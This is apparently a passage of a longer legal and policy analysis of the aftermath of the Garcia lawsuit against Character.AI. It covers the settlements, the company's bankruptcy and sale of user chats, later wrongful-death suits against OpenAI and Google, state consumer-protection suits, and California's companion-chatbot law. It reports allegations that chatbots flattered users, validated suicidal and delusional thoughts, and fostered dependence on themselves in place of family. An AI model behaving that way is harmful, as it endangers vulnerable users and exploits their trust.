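Horwitz noted that the circumstances of these chats were unclear. Coleman alleged that at least some of the users were children, but he did not give every user's age. If the users were adults, the chats would be weak evidence about the filters for teenagers, though they would still count against the company's general claims of safety.

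Sewell's conversations and those of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old whose parents sued in September 2025, took place before any of the measures, so they can't show whether the measures worked. Juliana mentioned her intention to die 55 times without the app alerting her parents, according to the *60 Minutes* report that Kentucky's lawyers cited. As the company announced them, neither the pop-up nor Parental Insights would have alerted her parents. The emails and user complaints for which Kentucky gave dates came from January, March and June 2025, after the teenage model arrived. They add to the evidence that the filters failed, but they predate the ban and can't show whether it worked.

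The company did not immediately respond to Reuters about the unredacted filing. A Google spokesman said it had played no role in developing Character.AI's products, which was also Google's position in Garcia's lawsuit. Oberoi (2026) reported in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* that he tried the app and could not reproduce the behaviour. One reporter's informal attempt is weak evidence of improvement, especially since he did not describe his method.

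According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), 40 attorneys general warned that the limits on minors were voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them. They gave the warning in a notice filed in the company's bankruptcy proceedings on 14 October 2026.

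## The settlement, the bankruptcy and the lawsuits that followed

On 7 January 2026 the parties told Judge Conway that they had agreed to a "mediated settlement in principle to resolve all claims between them", according to the notice quoted in The Sun Daily's *Google and Character.AI settle lawsuits over teen suicide linked to AI chatbot* (2026). Conway dismissed the case the same day. The dismissal was provisional, since the parties had 90 days to complete the settlement or show good cause to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The American Bazaar reported that the defendants also settled four other lawsuits by families in Texas, Colorado and New York. State governments could still sue, and Kentucky did so on 8 January.

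Finishing the settlement took nine months. *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026) traces the remaining steps through court filings. The plaintiff in the New York case described her agreement as part of a "global settlement" with "numerous claimants", which a California probate court approved in July. A referee approved the individual settlements on 11 October. Courts commonly have to approve settlements on behalf of children, which may explain some of the delay. On 15 October Garcia and Sewell's father filed a notice of dismissal with prejudice, so they cannot bring the same claims again. The Texas case ended the same way on 21 October, and by 25 October Moen counted three of the four other family suits as dismissed.

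The settlement terms are not on the docket, so the public does not know how much the families received or how much of it Google paid. Settling is not an admission of liability, and no court found any of the defendants liable. Calvert (2026), in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, quotes a joint statement in which Character.AI and the Social Media Victims Law Center, a law firm for the families, praised the company's "innovative and decisive steps with regard to AI safety and teens".

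The referee gave approval one day before Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy. The timing may be a coincidence, but the families had good reason to want approval before the filing, because people with unpaid claims against a bankrupt company usually have to wait with its other creditors.

### Whether the lawsuits ruined the company

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 of US bankruptcy law lets a company reorganise or sell its assets under court supervision. The company had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* quotes its chief executive, Colin Adams, blaming "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds".

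Adams also reported the company's costs and income to the court. The table uses the figures collected in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), with the 2026 totals converted to monthly averages.

| Item | $ million a month |
|---|---|
| Computing, 2024 | 13.8 |
| Computing, 2025 | 10.0 |
| Computing, January to August 2026 | 7.0 |
| Salaries and benefits, January to August 2026 | 2.5 |
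| Revenue from all sources, best month | 5.3 |
| Loss, as of August 2026 | 8 to 9 |

In its best month, the company's revenue was about half of what it spent on computing in an average month of 2025. It later cut costs by renting cheaper chips and adapting freely available models instead of developing its own, and it added advertising and in-app purchases. But computing and staff pay still came to about $9.5 million a month in 2026. If revenue had matched its best month every month, the company would still have lost about $4 million a month before legal fees.

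The same figures give a rough upper limit on the legal bills. Monthly revenue was at most $5.3 million and the monthly loss at most $9 million, so total costs were at most about $14.3 million a month. That leaves less than $5 million for everything other than computing and staff. The estimate combines an August loss with eight-month averages and may not include settlement payments, but it suggests that lawyers were not the largest expense. According to Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, the company said in its court filings that legal costs had contributed to the bankruptcy but that the business was unsustainable even without them.

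The lawsuits may have done more damage indirectly, by deterring investors. Koebler pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic also have very high costs but have repeatedly raised new money. Character.AI had raised $150 million in 2023 at a $1 billion valuation, but the wrongful-death suits and state investigations presumably made it harder to raise more. Investors would also have worried that its founders had returned to Google two months before Garcia sued, and that many employees later quit because they doubted the company would last. The lawsuits probably hastened the bankruptcy, but there is little sign that the company would have become profitable without them.

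### The sale and the children's chats

Disney opened the bidding with an offer of $20 million for a non-exclusive, perpetual licence to some of the company's intellectual property, along with certain legal claims the company held. The licence did not include the app or its users' data. Disney had already hired 66 of the company's 86 employees, according to *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda* (Stenlund, 2026). State attorneys general complained that the sale process favoured Disney over other bidders, but the bankruptcy judge let it go ahead.

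Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) explains that the states' notice of 14 October only reserved their right to object. They formally objected on 24 November, after the company had found an opening bidder for the app itself.

This bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, was a day old when the company selected it on 14 November. It offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on some liabilities. The company asked the court to keep the name of the bidder's financial backer confidential. Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the proposed agreement did not require the buyer to keep the existing privacy protections. The sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, about 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Besides the chats, the data included IP addresses, location-related information and risk scores that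 the company had assigned to users it flagged.

The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia argued that state law barred the company from selling this information, especially chats that users had written as minors. They also argued that the company could not transfer the app to a new owner without the safeguards that state consumer-protection and companion-chatbot laws require. The company had told users in its privacy policy that it did not sell their personal information, according to the California attorney general's release quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026).

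The company announced the result of the auction on 2 December (Character.AI Team, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Smirks and Pangs won the app, brand and models with a bid worth more than $32 million, and Disney won its licence for $20 million. The larger bid includes $24.7 million in cash, and the buyer's backer is an investment fund called Octave Fund I, according to Baig (*Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction*, 2026). The two bids together come to about a twentieth of the company's 2023 valuation.

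The company also said that no accounts or data of users under 18 would go to the buyer. That partly meets the states' main demand. But a child who signed up with a false adult birth date may still count as an adult. The promise also doesn't cover users who have turned 18 since they wrote their chats, because it depends on a user's current age, while the states' objection was partly about the user's age when writing.

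The sale still needs approval from Judge Brendan Shannon, who is due to hear the matter on 7 and 8 December. The company expects to complete both deals around 31 December. It wants to sell the assets "free and clear" of existing claims, according to the court notice in the Character.AI Team's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If the judge agrees, people with those claims would generally have to seek payment from what remains of the company rather than from the new owner.

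### What later lawsuits took from Garcia's

The case has most clearly influenced how families and their lawyers write their complaints. The table lists the main private lawsuits that followed. All the harms in it are allegations.

| Lawsuit | Filed | Main defendants | Alleged harm | Plaintiffs' lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A.F.*, Texas | December 2024 | Character Technologies, its founders, Google, Alphabet | Harm to minors | Social Media Victims Law Center |
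| *Raine*, California | August 2025 | OpenAI, Sam Altman | Suicide of a 16-year-old | Edelson |
| *Montoya* and two others, Colorado and New York | September 2025 | Character Technologies, Google | Suicide of Juliana Peralta, abuse of other teenagers | Social Media Victims Law Center |
| Seven suits, California | November 2025 | OpenAI, Altman | Harm to ChatGPT users | Social Media Victims Law Center, Tech Justice Law |
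| *First County Bank* | December 2025 | OpenAI, Altman, Microsoft | Killing of an 83-year-old by her son | Edelson |
| *Gavalas* | March 2026 | Google | Suicide of a 36-year-old | Edelson |
| Thirty suits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting | September 2026 | OpenAI | Deaths and injuries in a mass shooting | Edelson |

The Texas suit was closest to Garcia's. It named the same five defendants and relied on strict liability, negligence and a state law against deceptive trade practices. It came five months before Conway's order, so the ruling can't have inspired it. After the ruling, Tech Justice Law and the Social Media Victims Law Center, which was among the firms in Garcia's case, used the same approach against OpenAI. Garcia's suit therefore influenced other complaints partly because the same lawyers wrote them.

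In *Raine v. OpenAI*, another law firm has extended the approach to a general assistant, ChatGPT. Edelson, which is not in Law360's list of firms in Garcia's case, represents the parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16. They allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, validated his most self-destructive thoughts and worked to displace his family. Garcia had likewise alleged that chatbots took the place of the people in her son's life. The *Raine* and *First County Bank* complaints also use strict product liability, Calvert notes.

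OpenAI disputes what caused Adam's death and says he had earlier problems. It also says ChatGPT refused to answer many of his questions about self-harm and directed him to crisis services or people he trusted more than 100 times. If the logs show this, it is a better defence than Character Technologies could probably have offered for early 2024, when its app had no crisis pop-up. It would not fully answer the claim about dependence, though, because a teenager may still prefer talking to a chatbot that repeatedly recommends a hotline.

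Most of the cases against OpenAI are about GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model known for flattering users, which the company retired in February 2026. A California state court is handling most of them together as the "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", according to The Star's *After deaths, lawsuits against AI companies test a new strategy* (2026). Tech Justice Law filed four more on 14 October 2026 and expects them to join the group.

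Later plaintiffs have also applied the theory well beyond teenagers. According to Edelson (2026), *First County Bank* was the first wrongful-death case to link a chatbot to a homicide. The plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT strengthened a man's delusions about his mother over months of conversation before he killed her and himself. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT induced a shooter to attack people in rural Canada, according to a Guardian report posted on Edelson (2026)'s site. Conway recognised a duty towards Sewell, who used the app himself, and courts would have to extend it to people who never did. A defendant can also argue that the killer's own decision caused the harm.

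Garcia had to argue that Google was responsible for another company's app. In *Gavalas*, the chatbot is Google's own Gemini, so the plaintiff does not need the component-part theory. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, has also been sued, and its position is closer to Google's in Garcia's case.

### The state suits against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main charge in the October suits as being that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, particularly to parents. The states also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. They cite ChatGPT's flattery and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to make users dependent. Garcia had made a similar argument about the Characters her son talked to.

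These suits rest on consumer-protection law, which makes them easier to prove in some respects. A state can focus on what OpenAI told the public and whether it was true. It generally does not have to show that a chatbot caused a particular death, or that software is a product. The First Amendment is also less of an obstacle, because it does not protect false advertising. Garcia also made a deceptive-practices claim, but it was a small part of her case. The closer model for the states is probably their litigation against Meta over social media, which ended in a settlement in August 2026. Bernard and Hendrix found that many of the new claims repeat claims from that litigation.

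### The order as precedent

Conway's order binds no other court. Federal trial judges must follow the Supreme Court and the appeals court above them, but not one another, even within the same district. Her ruling that the app was a product also applied Florida law, while the consolidated OpenAI cases are in California's state courts. A judge there can adopt her reasoning if it seems persuasive. There is less to adopt on speech, because she only declined to decide that question at an early stage.

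Few other judges have had a chance to say whether they agree with Conway. Moen surveyed chatbot-harm cases on federal dockets and attorneys general's websites up to 25 October 2026 and listed hers as the only substantive ruling. The Texas case ended without a decision on its merits, and no court had ruled on the state suits against OpenAI. The survey did not cover private suits in state courts, and the next important ruling may well come from one of those.

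The settlement is part of the reason, because federal judges in Texas, Colorado and New York had nearly identical claims against the same companies and would have been the obvious ones to test Conway's reasoning. By settling all five cases together, the defendants avoided the risk that other judges would agree with her. The families avoided the risk that a judge would instead agree with Calvert, who thinks the First Amendment protects chatbot output and argues that such protection would defeat most negligence claims.

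### Testimony and legislation

On 16 September 2025, while the lawsuit was still going on, Garcia told a Senate subcommittee that chatbots had "manipulated and sexually groomed" her son. Senators did not have to decide whether this was true, so her testimony could influence legislation without the proof needed for a verdict.

California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, was already almost finished. The legislature had passed it a few days earlier, after Garcia had publicly supported it, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October. Her lawsuit and campaigning are therefore likelier influences on it than her Senate testimony. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. Under it, companies must:

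- maintain and publish a procedure for dealing with suicidal users, including referral to crisis services;
- tell users they know to be minors that they are talking to an AI, and remind them at least every three hours to take a break;
- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for those minors or telling them to engage in sexual conduct.

People injured by a violation can sue for damages. Their case is simpler than Garcia's was because they do not need to show that a chatbot is a product or persuade a judge to recognise a new duty of care. But the rules for minors apply only when the company knows that a user is a minor, so a false birth date could get around those rules too. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have barred children from using companion chatbots unless the makers could rule out certain harms.

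The proposed federal GUARD Act goes further than California's law. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it six weeks after Garcia testified before a subcommittee Hawley chaired. It would ban companion chatbots for minors and require companies to verify users' ages, replacing voluntary limits like Character.AI's with a legal duty. Unless the bill becomes law before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.
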